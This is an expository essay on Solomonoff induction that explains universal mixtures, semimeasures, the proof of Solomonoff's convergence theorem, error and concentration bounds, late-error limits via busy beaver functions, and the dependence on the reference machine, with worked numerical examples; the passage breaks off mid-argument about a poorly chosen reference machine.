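# What Solomonoff's convergence theorem guarantees, and where it stops

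## What is a universal mixture predictor?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that describes a single method for predicting the next symbol of any sequence. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) published the idea in 1964. In 1978 he proved its central theorem: whenever a computable probability distribution generates the sequence, the method's predictions converge to the true probabilities and its expected total error is finite.

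Many accounts of inductive reasoning rule out a universal method. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes the usual Bayesian view that no prior (the assignment of probabilities from which learning starts) is universal, because every prior carries assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue instead that Solomonoff's scheme solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. The disagreement is about the theorem's conditions, which depend on a few definitions, and not about the theorem itself.

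### Measures and their predictions

The task is to predict a sequence of bits, one at a time. At each step, a predictor assigns probabilities to the next bit being 0 or 1, using only the realised history, meaning the bits observed so far. The restriction to bits is mild. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that classification and regression problems can be turned into problems of continuing a sequence, and the main results carry over to any finite alphabet.

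A measure μ assigns each finite string x the probability that the sequence begins with x. The empty string must have probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) must equal μ(x), where x0 and x1 stand for x followed by one more bit. For a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7, μ(1) = 0.7, μ(11) = 0.49 and μ(10) = 0.21, and the last two add up to the first. The conditional probability that the next bit is 1 is μ(1|x) = μ(x1)/μ(x). For this coin it is 0.7 whatever x is, but in general it can depend on the whole history. Multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities together gives a measure, so measures and predictors are equivalent, apart from complications over strings of probability zero. The measure that generates the data is called the source.

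A measure μ is computable if there is a program that takes any string x and any desired precision and returns μ(x) to that precision. The 0.7 coin is computable. So is the measure that puts all its probability on the binary digits of π, because a program can print those digits. A fixed computable sequence is therefore a special case of a computable source. A coin is not computable if no program can approximate its bias to arbitrary precision.

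### Mixing over everything computable

Suppose now that the source is unknown, except that it appears somewhere in a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. The Bayesian response is to give each measure on the list a positive weight, with weights that sum to at most 1, and to add the measures up:

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

The mixture's predictions are the ratios ξ(x1)/ξ(x) and ξ(x0)/ξ(x). If the list contains only the 0.7 coin and a fair coin, with weight 1/2 each, then ξ(1) = 0.6 and ξ(11) = 0.37, so after a single 1 the mixture gives another 1 a probability of 0.37/0.6, about 0.617. Updating the weights gives the same number. The first 1 shifts them from 1/2 each to 7/12 and 5/12, in proportion to the probability each coin gave it, and 0.617 is the average of 0.7 and 0.5 under the new weights.

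Every term in the sum is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as each term, which gives ξ(x) ≥ wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i. This property is called dominance, and the convergence theorem follows from it. In general, ξ dominates μ if there is a constant w > 0 such that ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every finite string x. This condition is demanding because the same w must work for every string. For example, the fair coin does not dominate the 0.7 coin, because the probability it gives a string of n ones is only (5/7)ⁿ times the probability the 0.7 coin gives it, and this factor shrinks towards zero as n grows.

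Every computable measure has a program, and programs are finite strings, so the computable measures are countable and a mixture can give all of them a positive weight. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four models of induction, with few rigorous results. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, identifies one of these models as this mixture of proper, computable measures, and adds that Solomonoff had already seen its drawback, which is that the mixture is not computable and so is not in the class it mixes.

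No choice of weights avoids this. If a program could list all the computable measures, another program could compute a mixture of them. It would give the i-th measure the weight 2⁻ⁱ and stop adding terms once the remaining weights summed to less than the required precision. The result would be a computable measure that dominates every computable measure. A diagonal argument going back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no such measure exists, so no program can list all the computable measures.

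The same problem arises for ordinary functions on the natural numbers, where the solution is easier to see. If a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that return a value for every input, then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and return a value for every input. But g differs from every fₙ at the input n, so the list would be incomplete. The contradiction disappears if we also allow functions that return no value for some inputs, because fₙ(n) may then have no value to add 1 to. This larger class is easy to list by listing all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs.

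### Semimeasures

Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, took the corresponding step for probabilities. In their 1970 survey *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, Zvonkin and Levin observe that no computable measure is universal and give this as one reason for introducing a broader concept.

A program can read fair coin flips as input and print bits that it cannot later erase. If it keeps printing forever with probability 1, its output follows a computable measure. But a program may also stop printing. For example, it might simulate the 0.7 coin but have a 0.1 chance of stopping for good before each toss. Its output then begins with 1 with probability 0.63 and with 0 with probability 0.27. These add up to 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the probability that the program prints nothing. A semimeasure is a function ν that allows for such missing probability: ν of the empty string is at most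 1, and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) for every string x.

Allowing programs that may stop printing also means that some output probabilities are computable only in a weaker sense: a program can approximate them from below. Consider a program that flips its coin until the first head, on flip number n, and prints a zero for each flip. It then runs the n-th program on a list of all programs, and if that program halts, it prints ones forever. The output begins with n zeros and a 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ if the n-th program halts, and with probability 0 if it does not. Computing this probability exactly for every n would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. But a program can approximate it by giving the estimate 0 while the n-th program runs and 2⁻ⁿ once it halts. The estimate never exceeds the true value and eventually reaches it, but while it is 0, there is no general way to tell whether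 it is final. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it in this way, with estimates that never decrease and that converge to the true value.

The two relaxations add something new only when combined. Hutter (2005) notes in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that a proper measure that is lower semicomputable is also computable. The probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to 1, so lower bounds on the others give an upper bound on any one of them. If some probability leaks away, the sum falls below 1 by an unknown amount, and it can remain uncertain how close an approximation is.

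Levin showed that the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly the output distributions of programs of this kind, up to a technicality about the empty string. A list of these programs is therefore a list of the semimeasures, with repetitions.

### Two ways to build M

The standard weights depend on program length. Fix one universal computer, able to run every program, as the reference machine. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on that machine, and the universal mixture M is

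M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where the sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν. A semimeasure with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight. The weights sum to at most 1 because the reference machine accepts only self-delimiting programs, none of which is the beginning of another. Every computable measure is in the class, so M dominates every possible computable source μ, with the constant 2^(−K(μ)).

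Unlike Solomonoff's first mixture, M belongs to its own class. It is a semimeasure because it is a weighted sum of semimeasures, and a program can approximate it from below. The program works through the list of semimeasures, raising its estimate of each ν(x) as the computation continues and raising the weight of ν whenever it finds a shorter description of ν. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) remarks that most classes do not contain their own mixture.

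How much this matters for prediction is debatable. Hutter grants that membership in the class is not important by itself, but thinks it matters that M is computable in some sense, however weak. Of the classes of measures and semimeasures he compared, the lower semicomputable semimeasures form the largest one with a dominating predictor that a program can approximate. Sterkenburg objects that the mixture over computable measures also converges for every computable source, and that it gives genuine probabilities. He argues that anyone willing to accept an incomputable predictor can use this simpler mixture. He is right about convergence to computable sources, since both mixtures dominate every such source. M's advantage is that a program can approximate its values from below.

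The other construction does without an explicit list of hypotheses. Feed the reference machine with fair coin flips and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. A particular program of length ℓ comes up by chance with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. To avoid counting anything twice, Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, admits only programs that would no longer produce x without their last bit. A string has a high probability if it has a short program or a great many longer ones. M leaks here for the same reason as before: some inputs lead the machine to print x and then nothing more.

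The coin-flip construction also gives a mixture. An input to the reference machine consists of a code for some machine number i, followed by an input for that machine. Random flips begin with a code of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). After the code, the reference machine behaves like machine i on random flips, so its output follows the semimeasure νᵢ. Summing over i gives a weighted sum of all the νᵢ. For a long time, the published results showed only that the two constructions agree up to constant factors, meaning that each is at least a fixed multiple of the other. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved a stronger result in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. If the weights may be any positive numbers that sum to at most 1 and that a program can approximate from below, then every coin-flip construction is a universal mixture and every universal mixture arises from some universal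 machine, again leaving aside the empty string. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that the weights can even be computable and sum to exactly 1.

Nobody can compute M, but its values can sometimes be estimated roughly. To print n zeros and then a 1, a program mainly has to specify n, which takes K(n) bits. The probability of n zeros stays above a fixed constant, because "print zeros forever" is a short program. M therefore gives a 1 after n zeros a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)). *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2006) uses this relation in an example. For most n this probability is close to 1/n. Zvonkin and Levin warn against reading too much into such figures. After ten thousand years of sunrises, the chance of no sunrise tomorrow would be about one in 3,650,000 only if we knew nothing else about the sun.

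### What the choice of machine leaves open

M depends on the reference machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine alters K(μ) by at most the length of that program and M by at most a constant factor, which can be large. Solomonoff regarded this freedom as useful because someone with prior knowledge can build it into the machine by giving short codes to concepts that are likely to matter. Sterkenburg reports that the dependence is widely seen as a main challenge for the theory, because choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights, and how to choose a prior was the original problem.

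Two semimeasures that agree to within a constant factor can still disagree about the next bit, because the probability that a 1 follows x is the semimeasure's value at x1 divided by its value at x. Two semimeasures that never differ by more than a factor of 2 can have the same value at x while one has twice the other's value at x1. For example, one could give the next 1 a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.4. Both may converge to the true probabilities on almost every sequence and still disagree on exceptional ones.

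A universal semimeasure is any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. Every universal mixture is one, but Wood and colleagues showed that the converse fails. Their proof uses the leak, which is the probability lost when the output stops at a given string. Given any program that prints x, one can write another that runs it until it has printed as many bits as x has and then stops. The new program is longer by a fixed number of bits plus K of that length, so every universal mixture leaks some fraction of its probability at every string. But one can take a universal semimeasure, halve its values on all strings of two or more bits, and set the values of 0 and 1 to 1/2 each. The result still dominates everything in the class, yet it leaks nothing at the first step, so it cannot be a universal mixture. Solomonoff's theorem needs only dominance, so it holds for all universal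 semimeasures, but one of the later results on individual random sequences holds only for universal mixtures.

Because of the leak, M's probabilities for the next bit sum to less than 1. Solomonoff rescaled them to sum to 1. The normalised predictor gives the next 1 the probability M(x1)/(M(x0) + M(x1)), and likewise for 0, so values of 0.63 and 0.27 become 0.7 and 0.3. The products of the rescaled predictions along each string form a proper measure. Rescaling never lowers a value, so the normalised predictor keeps M's dominance, but it is no longer lower semicomputable. Hutter notes that a program can still approximate the normalised values, though its estimates may now rise or fall as they converge. He finds M more convenient for questions about algorithms and the normalised form better suited to questions about probability.

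## What does Solomonoff's theorem say, and why is the total error finite?

Solomonoff's theorem compares two sets of predictions. One set consists of the true probabilities, which only someone who knew the source μ could give. The other comes from M, whose definition does not single out μ in any way. At each step, the error is the squared difference between the two probabilities that the next bit is 0. If μ is computable, then

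E Σ (M(0|past) − μ(0|past))² ≤ ½ · K(μ) · ln 2.

The sum runs over all time steps, and "past" means the bits before the current step. E is the expectation, the average over everything the source might produce, weighted by probability. If f depends only on the first n bits, E f is the sum of μ(x)·f(x) over all strings x of length n.

Each bit in the shortest program for μ adds about 0.35 to the bound. If that program is 100 bits long, the expected total error is at most 35, however many predictions M makes. The formula holds exactly for the universal mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)). Other universal semimeasures may dominate μ with a smaller constant, which adds an amount to the bound that doesn't depend on μ. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the bound for a source with a k-bit program as k ln √2 plus a constant, where ln √2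 = ½ ln 2.

The convergence claim is older than the bound. In a 1967 report, included in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff announced that his methods give the correct probabilities for sufficiently long sequences. The 1978 paper added a bound on the total error. Its abstract gives this bound as −½ ln C, where C is the constant with which the predictor dominates the source. Setting C to 2^(−K(μ)) gives the formula above.

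### The proof

The proof first measures error in a different way and converts to squared differences only at the end. Suppose that the true probabilities of the next bit are p(0) and p(1), and that a predictor gives q(0) and q(1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

p(0) · ln(p(0)/q(0)) + p(1) · ln(p(1)/q(1)).

This is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the probability p gave the actual bit to the probability q gave it. It is 0 if p and q agree and positive otherwise. For a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7 and a predictor that assigns 1 a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.082. The same definition applies to strings of length n, with one term for each string.

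Dominance immediately limits the divergence between μ and M over whole strings. Since M(x) ≥ w·μ(x), the ratio μ(x)/M(x) is at most 1/w for every string that μ can produce. Its logarithm is therefore at most ln(1/w), and so is the average of that logarithm:

E ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ ln(1/w).

The same w works for strings of every length, so the right-hand side does not grow with n. For M, w is 2^(−K(μ)) and ln(1/w) is K(μ)·ln 2.

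The next step splits this quantity into contributions from single predictions. The probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its bits, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Writing xₜ for the bit at step t,

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) = Σ ln(μ(xₜ|past)/M(xₜ|past)).

(If M gives the empty string a value below 1, the right-hand side is slightly smaller than the left, and the bound below still holds.) With the past at step t held fixed, averaging the t-th term over the two possible values of the next bit gives exactly the divergence between μ's prediction and M's at that step. The expected sum of all the one-step divergences is therefore at most ln(1/w). In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter describes this inequality as the basis of all error estimates.

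It remains to compare the divergence at one step with the squared difference. If y is the true probability of a 0 and z is the predicted one, then

y · ln(y/z) + (1−y) · ln((1−y)/(1−z)) ≥ 2(y−z)².

We can prove the inequality by holding y fixed and varying z. Both sides are 0 at z = y. The left side minus the right side has derivative (z−y)·(1/(z(1−z)) − 4). The second factor is never negative, because z(1−z) is at most 1/4. The difference therefore shrinks as z rises towards y and grows after z passes y, so it is never below 0. For the 0.7 coin and the prediction 0.5, the left side is 0.082 and the right side is 0.08, so the two sides can be nearly equal. Summing the inequality over all steps and dividing by 2 gives the theorem.

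The proof also explains why large errors cannot go on forever. The ratio M(x)/μ(x) compares the probability M assigned to the data so far with the true probability. At each step the logarithm of this ratio falls, on average, by the divergence at that step, but dominance means that the ratio can never drop below w. If M kept making errors of the same size, the ratio would eventually fall below w. The fair coin does not dominate the 0.7 coin, so its ratio has no such lower bound, and the logarithm falls by 0.082 per step on average without end.

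None of these steps depends on the hypotheses being programs. Computability matters only because it puts μ on the list of hypotheses and so guarantees a positive w. The proof therefore applies to any weighted mixture that includes the source, with ½ ln(1/w) as the bound, and *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the theory to arbitrary classes and weights in this way. The proof also works for larger alphabets. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) defines the error at a step as the sum of the squared differences for all symbols and bounds the expected total by K(μ)·ln 2. For a binary predictor whose probabilities sum to 1, the two squared differences are equal, so counting only one of them halves the bound.

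### Why the missing probability does no harm

The comparison with the squared difference was made for predicted probabilities that sum to 1, but M's can sum to less. Suppose the true probabilities of 0 and 1 are 0.7 and 0.3, and M gives them 0.63 and 0.27. Adding the missing 0.1 to M's value for 1 raises it to 0.37. M's prediction for 0 has not changed, so its squared difference is still 0.0049. The divergence falls from 0.105 to 0.011, because raising a predicted probability can only lower the divergence. The inequality holds for the adjusted prediction, since 0.011 is more than twice 0.0049, so it also holds for the original, which has a larger divergence and the same squared difference. This adjustment is possible at every step, so the theorem covers M itself. Solomonoff stated his result for the normalised predictor and credits the computer scientist Peter Gács with the version for M.

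The same calculation also limits the total missing probability. If an amount u is missing at some step, M's divergence at that step is the divergence of the normalised predictor plus ln(1/(1−u)). In the example, the normalised predictor is exactly right, so the whole divergence of 0.105 is ln(1/0.9). The normalised predictor's divergence is never negative and ln(1/(1−u)) is at least u, so the expected total of the missing probability is at most K(μ)·ln 2. Solomonoff proved this bound in a 2008 note.

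Rescaling removes the second part, so the normalised predictor has a smaller total divergence than M does. Solomonoff considered this a big advantage and wrote that the normalised predictor can converge much more rapidly. But the advantage is limited, because rescaling only removes part of M's total divergence, which is at most K(μ)·ln 2. Both predictors have a finite expected total error.

### From the average to almost every sequence

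The theorem is about an average, but anyone who uses a predictor sees only one history. Let S be the total squared error along a single infinite sequence, and let B be the bound on its expectation. S is never negative, so the probability that it exceeds 10B is at most 1/10. Otherwise, these sequences alone would raise the average above B. For the same reason, S exceeds 1000B with a probability of at most 1/1000, and so on for every multiple of B. An infinite S would exceed all of these multiples, so the probability that S is infinite must be 0. (For large totals these probabilities are far from the best available, as Hutter and Muchnik show.)

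A sum of infinitely many non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms go to 0. The difference between M(0|past) and μ(0|past) therefore goes to 0 almost surely, and the same holds for the probability of a 1. The true probabilities themselves do not have to converge. If a source alternates between a 0.7 coin and a 0.2 coin, M's predictions eventually alternate in nearly the same way.

Predictions can converge almost surely even when the expected total error is infinite. Laplace's rule for estimating a coin's bias is an example. After n tosses with k ones, it gives a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) that the next toss is a 1. On the 0.7 coin, its predictions converge to 0.7 almost surely, by the law of large numbers. But its expected squared error after n tosses is close to 0.21/n, and the sum of these errors grows without limit, roughly as 0.21·ln n. M does better in the long run because the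 0.7 coin has a program and therefore a positive weight. Laplace's rule corresponds to spreading the weight evenly over all biases between 0 and 1, so no single bias has positive weight.

The expected total squared error can be infinite even if the total is finite on almost every sequence. Suppose the source is a fair coin, and a predictor gives 1 the correct probability of 0.5 until the first 0 appears, at step n. It then gives 1 a probability of 0.9 for the next 2ⁿ steps and 0.5 after that. Its total squared error is 0.16·2ⁿ, or 0 if a 0 never appears, so it is always finite. But the first 0 comes at step n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible n contributes 0.16 to the expectation, and these contributions add up to infinity. Solomonoff's bound on the expectation is therefore stronger than a guarantee that the predictions converge or that the total is finite on almost every sequence.

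As argued above, the bound is strong enough to show that the difference between the predictions converges to zero with μ-probability 1, and Chernov and colleagues draw this conclusion directly from it. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states the bound correctly but says it is not strong enough to yield convergence with μ-probability 1, and relies instead on a convergence theorem for submartingales, a class of random processes.

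The remark is correct for a stronger kind of convergence, in which the ratio of M's probability for the bit that occurs to its true probability goes to 1. Suppose that a source prints a 1 at step t with probability 1/t, independently of the past, and that from step 3 on a predictor gives it probability 2/t. The squared differences are 1/t², so their sum is finite. But 1/t shrinks so slowly that 1s almost surely keep appearing forever, and each time the predictor's probability is twice the true one. M cannot behave like this, because its expected sum of divergences stays below K(μ)·ln 2, whereas the sum in this example grows roughly as 0.31·ln n. The squared-error form of the theorem is easier to read, but it leaves out this bound on the divergences, which the proof also establishes. The ratio for M does converge to 1 almost surely, a result that Hutter and Muchnik attribute to Gács and derive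 using the Hellinger distance.

### When the source is a single computable sequence

If μ puts all its probability on one computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π, the proof becomes much shorter. The true probability of the next bit is always 1, so M's error is simply 1 − M(next bit|past). Every initial segment x of the sequence has μ(x) = 1, and dominance gives M(x) ≥ w. Since M(x) is at most the product of M's predictions so far, the sum of ln(1/M(next bit|past)) can never exceed ln(1/w). For any probability p, 1−p is at most ln(1/p), and therefore

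Σ (1 − M(next bit|past)) ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

As before, other universal semimeasures need an additive constant, which Bauwens and Kuznetsov include.

This result is stronger than the general theorem because it bounds the sum of the errors, not just the sum of their squares. Errors of 1/t at each step t would have a finite sum of squares, but this result rules them out because their own sum is infinite. The bound also doesn't average over sequences. A computable sequence is the only one its source can produce, so it has probability 1 and can't belong to an exceptional set of probability 0. M's predictions therefore converge on every computable sequence.

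It follows that someone who always guesses the bit to which M gives the higher value will be wrong only finitely many times. Whenever a guess is wrong, M gave the actual bit at most 1/2, so the value of M for the data so far falls by at least half. That value starts at no more than 1 and can never drop below 2^(−K(μ)), so there are at most K(μ) wrong guesses. If the shortest program for the binary digits of π on the reference machine has 1,000 bits, the guesser makes at most 1,000 mistakes and from some point on predicts every digit correctly.

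Chernov and colleagues remark that for binary sequences this is the best one can expect, because each step reveals only one bit of information about the source. No method of guessing can do much better on all computable sequences. For any method, computable or not, and any number k, there is a string of k bits in which every bit is the opposite of what the method guesses. A program that prints this string followed by endless zeros needs only slightly more than k bits, so the method makes at least k mistakes on a sequence whose complexity is at most slightly above k.

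When the source is random, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will in most cases make infinitely many mistakes, so Solomonoff's predictor M is judged by how many extra mistakes it makes. Hutter studied predictors that guess at random, choosing 1 with the probability they assign to it. He pointed out that the squared-error bound does not show that the expected number of extra mistakes is finite. The bound allows the chance of a wrong guess at step n to be about 1/n² with the true probabilities and about 1/n with M. The expected number of mistakes would then be finite with the true probabilities and infinite with M.

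The bound on the divergence excludes this. Let H be the expected total divergence and let E_μ be the expected number of mistakes with the true probabilities. Hutter proved that the normalised predictor's expected number of mistakes differs from E_μ by less than

H + √(2 · E_μ · H).

For the 0.7 coin, suppose H is at most 69, which corresponds to a program of about 100 bits. Random guessing with the true probabilities is wrong 42% of the time, or about 420,000 times in a million tosses. By the formula, the normalised predictor is expected to make at most about 7,700 more mistakes, less than 2% of that number. This percentage shrinks towards 0 as the sequence gets longer. If E_μ is 0, as it is for a computable sequence, the expected number of mistakes is at most H.

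### A mixture of two hypotheses

Nobody can compute M's errors exactly, but the proof also applies to mixtures small enough to work out by hand. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) uses a two-member class in one of its proofs: a fair coin and a source that always prints 1. If "always 1" has a weight of 1/4 and the fair coin has a weight of 3/4, the mixture gives a string of n ones the probability 1/4 + (3/4)·2⁻ⁿ. When the data are all 1s, the mixture's predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the value of this formula at n + 1 divided by its value at n.

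| 1s seen so far | Current weight of "always 1" | Probability of another 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.786 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.864 | 0.136 |
| 4 | 0.842 | 0.921 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.957 | 0.043 |

After n ones the error is 3/(2ⁿ⁺¹ + 6), so it roughly halves at each step once n is large. The errors sum to about 1.19. The true source is "always 1", with w = 1/4, so the deterministic bound is ln 4, or about 1.39. The bound is larger than the sum only because it replaces 1−p with ln(1/p). At the first step, for example, the error is 0.375 and the logarithm is 0.470. The logarithms sum to exactly ln 4 because the probability of n ones tends to 1/4 as n grows.

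If the fair coin is the source instead and the predictor is the same mixture, w is 3/4, so the general theorem bounds the expected total squared error by ½·ln(4/3), or about 0.144. The mixture's predictions are wrong only while every bit so far has been a 1. The first 0 reduces the weight of "always 1" to zero, and from then on the mixture gives each bit a probability of exactly 0.5. A longer run of ones produces a larger error, but each additional 1 makes the run half as likely. Multiplying each step's squared error by the probability that no 0 has yet appeared, then summing over all steps, gives an expected total of about 0.098.

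If a fair coin lands 1 forever, the mixture's probability for the next 1 approaches 1 while the true probability remains 0.5. The squared error at each step therefore approaches 0.25, and the total is infinite. This does not contradict the theorem, because a fair coin produces this sequence with probability 0. An endless run of ones fails even the simplest test for a fair coin, but some universal semimeasures also fail to converge to the true probabilities on a sequence that passes every effective test.

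## When can the errors come, and how large is the bound?

A finite total limits the number of large errors. For a source with a 100-bit program, the expected total squared error is at most about 34.7. Each step at which M's probability is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most 3,466. The expected number is at most 139 for errors of 0.5 or more, and about 347,000 for errors of 0.01 or more.

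The calculation doesn't depend on the order of the steps. The large errors could all come within the first few thousand predictions, or some could come after a trillion nearly perfect ones.

### How far the total can exceed its average

The figure of 3,466 is a limit on an average, and a single history might do worse. The simple argument used earlier shows only that the total exceeds ten times its bound with a probability of at most 1/10. Hutter and Muchnik obtained a much stronger result with a different measure of error, the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

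h = (√M(0|past) − √μ(0|past))² + (√M(1|past) − √μ(1|past))².

If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the predictor gives 0.5 to each bit, h is about 0.042, close to the squared difference of 0.04. For predictions that sum to 1, h is never smaller than the squared difference. The expected sum of h over all steps is at most ln(1/w), where w is the dominance constant. The probability that the sum reaches ln(1/w) + c is at most e^(−c/2).

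For the 100-bit source, ln(1/w) is about 69.3. If the normalised predictor is off by 0.1 or more on at least 9,000 steps, the sum of h is at least 90, which is 20.7 above ln(1/w). The probability of that many errors is less than 1 in 30,000. If we knew only that the average number of such errors is at most 3,466, we could conclude only that the probability is at most 39%.

The proof builds an auxiliary predictor R. At each step, multiply the true probability of each bit by M's probability for it and take the square root. Let N be the sum of the two results. Multiplying out the squares in h shows that N is at most 1 − h/2, which is at most e^(−h/2). Dividing the two results by N gives probabilities that sum to 1, and these are R's predictions. The probability R gives to a whole string x is then at least

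√(μ(x) · M(x)) · e^(½ Σh) ≥ μ(x) · √w · e^(½ Σh),

where the inequality uses dominance. R's probabilities for all strings of a given length sum to 1, so the expectation of e^(½ Σh) is at most 1/√w. If Σh reaches ln(1/w) + c, this exponential is at least e^(c/2)/√w, which is e^(c/2) times the limit on its average. That can happen with a probability of at most e^(−c/2). Hutter and Muchnik add that the factor ½ in the exponent is the best possible for M, because any larger factor makes the expectation infinite for some computable source.

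### Errors that jump up at simple numbers

Large totals are therefore very unlikely, but the errors need not shrink steadily. Even on the sequence 000…, M's error rises and falls forever. As noted earlier, M gives a 1 after n zeros a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), and K(n) depends on how simple n is to describe as well as how large it is. A typical number with 1,000 binary digits has a complexity of about 1,000 + K(1000) bits, because a program has to contain the digits and how many there are. The complexity of 2^1000 is only about K(1000). Up to a constant factor, M's probability of a 1 is therefore 2^1000 times as high after 2^1000 zeros as it is when the number of zeros is typical and about as large.

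*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) proves a version of this for all binary sequences. Up to constant factors, M's probability for the wrong bit at step n is at least 2^(−K(n)) and at most 2^(2k − K(n)), where k is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the first n bits.

The lower bound comes from programs like those behind M's leak, which copy another program's output up to a given length and stop. Here they print the wrong bit before stopping, and the added code takes K(n) bits plus a constant. The upper bound comes from the strings that follow the true sequence up to some step n and then have the wrong bit. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so M's values for them sum to at most 1. These values form a distribution over n that a program can approximate from below, and no such distribution can exceed 2^(−K(n)) by more than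 a factor that depends on the program. That program has to compute the sequence, which accounts for one k in the exponent. The other k comes from dividing by M's value for the data so far, which is at least 2^(−k).

For the all-zeros sequence, k is a small constant and the two bounds are close. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the upper bound is useless until K(n) exceeds 200, because until then it stays above 1. Ignoring constants, this requires an n with more than 50 digits. Hutter describes these bounds on single predictions as weak.

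He also defends the jumps. He points out that people did expect computer failures on 1 January 2000, and that cell counts in an early embryo follow the powers of two. On most simple dates nothing unusual happens, but the jumps have a finite sum, so they cannot be large very often. He adds that we rarely know exactly when a sequence began, and averaging over the possible starting points would smooth the jumps out. This last reply applies only when the starting point is unknown; otherwise, M's predictions keep their jumps.

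The jumps also rule out any computable guarantee on the speed of convergence. Suppose a computable function g(n) tended to 0 and was always above M's error on the all-zeros sequence. Then log₂(1/g(n)) would be, up to a constant, a computable lower bound on K(n) that grows without limit. Kolmogorov proved that no such bound exists, and *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) derives this from a version of Berry's paradox. With such a bound, a short program could find and print a number whose complexity is provably above a million bits, but the program would itself be a description of that number far shorter than a million bits.

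### A nearly total error at a late step

On the all-zeros sequence, the jumps in M's error become small, but the error can be large on a sequence where the bit M thinks unlikely does occur. If the source prints m ones and then zeros forever, M gives the first 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(m)). If m is 10^100 and has a 50-bit program, this probability is around 10^(−15), so M's error is almost 1 even after 10^100 predictions, nearly all of them excellent.

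The theorem allows this because the source has a short program, which needs the 50 bits for m and a fixed number of further bits to print the ones and switch to zeros. The logarithm of 1/M at the switch is about 50 · ln 2. That is nearly all of the K(μ) · ln 2 that the bound allows for the whole sequence, and it leaves only a constant that does not depend on m for all the other steps. The same failure adds only about 1 to the sum of squared differences.

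For sequences with programs of at most k bits, there is a latest step at which a large error can occur, because there are only finitely many such programs and M converges on every computable sequence. But no single program can compute an upper limit on this step for every k.

To see why, let B(k) be the largest number that a program of at most k bits can print. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (2017) compares several functions of this kind, which descend from one that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. All of them grow faster than any computable function. The source that prints B(k) ones and then zeros has complexity at most k + c, where c is a constant. For large k, M's error at the switch to zeros is above ½. Suppose a computable function T(k) were an upper limit on the time of the last error above ½ for every source of complexity at most k. Then T(k + c) would be larger than B(k) for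 every large k, which is impossible because T(k + c) is also a computable function of k.

Knowing that a source has a 100-bit program therefore gives no usable number of observations after which M's predictions can be relied on. Hutter likewise notes that, after a fixed number of observations, the bounds on total error give no guarantee for the next prediction.

M's errors can come late because its class of hypotheses is large enough to include, for example, a coin whose bias changes after a trillion tosses. A mixture that contains only coins with fixed computable biases excludes such hypotheses. If its weights are based on program length, Hutter states that the expected Hellinger distance at step n is at most a constant times K(θ)/n, where θ is the true bias. This bounds the error at every step, but it requires knowing in advance that the source is such a coin.

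### How the reference machine changes the bound

K(μ) depends on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes the bound on the number of wrong guesses on a computable sequence by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states this loosely, as a conclusion about the number of wrong guesses itself. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the error bounds arbitrarily large.

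Both statements are correct because they differ in whether we choose the machines or the sequence first, as Sterkenburg explains. If we first fix two machines, the difference between a sequence's complexities on them, divided by the sequence's length, goes to 0 as the sequence grows. If we first fix the sequence, we can then choose machines that make the difference any size.

A poor choice of reference machine can also make the predictions themselves bad for as long as one likes. For any string x of N bits, such as a record of rainy and dry days, one can build a machine that reads its input in pairs of bits and counts how many times it reads 00 before any other pair. If it reads 00 k times, with k less than N, and then a different pair, it prints the first k bits of x, then the opposite of the next bit, then endless zeros. If it reads 00 N times, it runs the rest of its input on the original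 reference machine. The new machine is universal because it can run any of the original machine's programs after 2N zeros.

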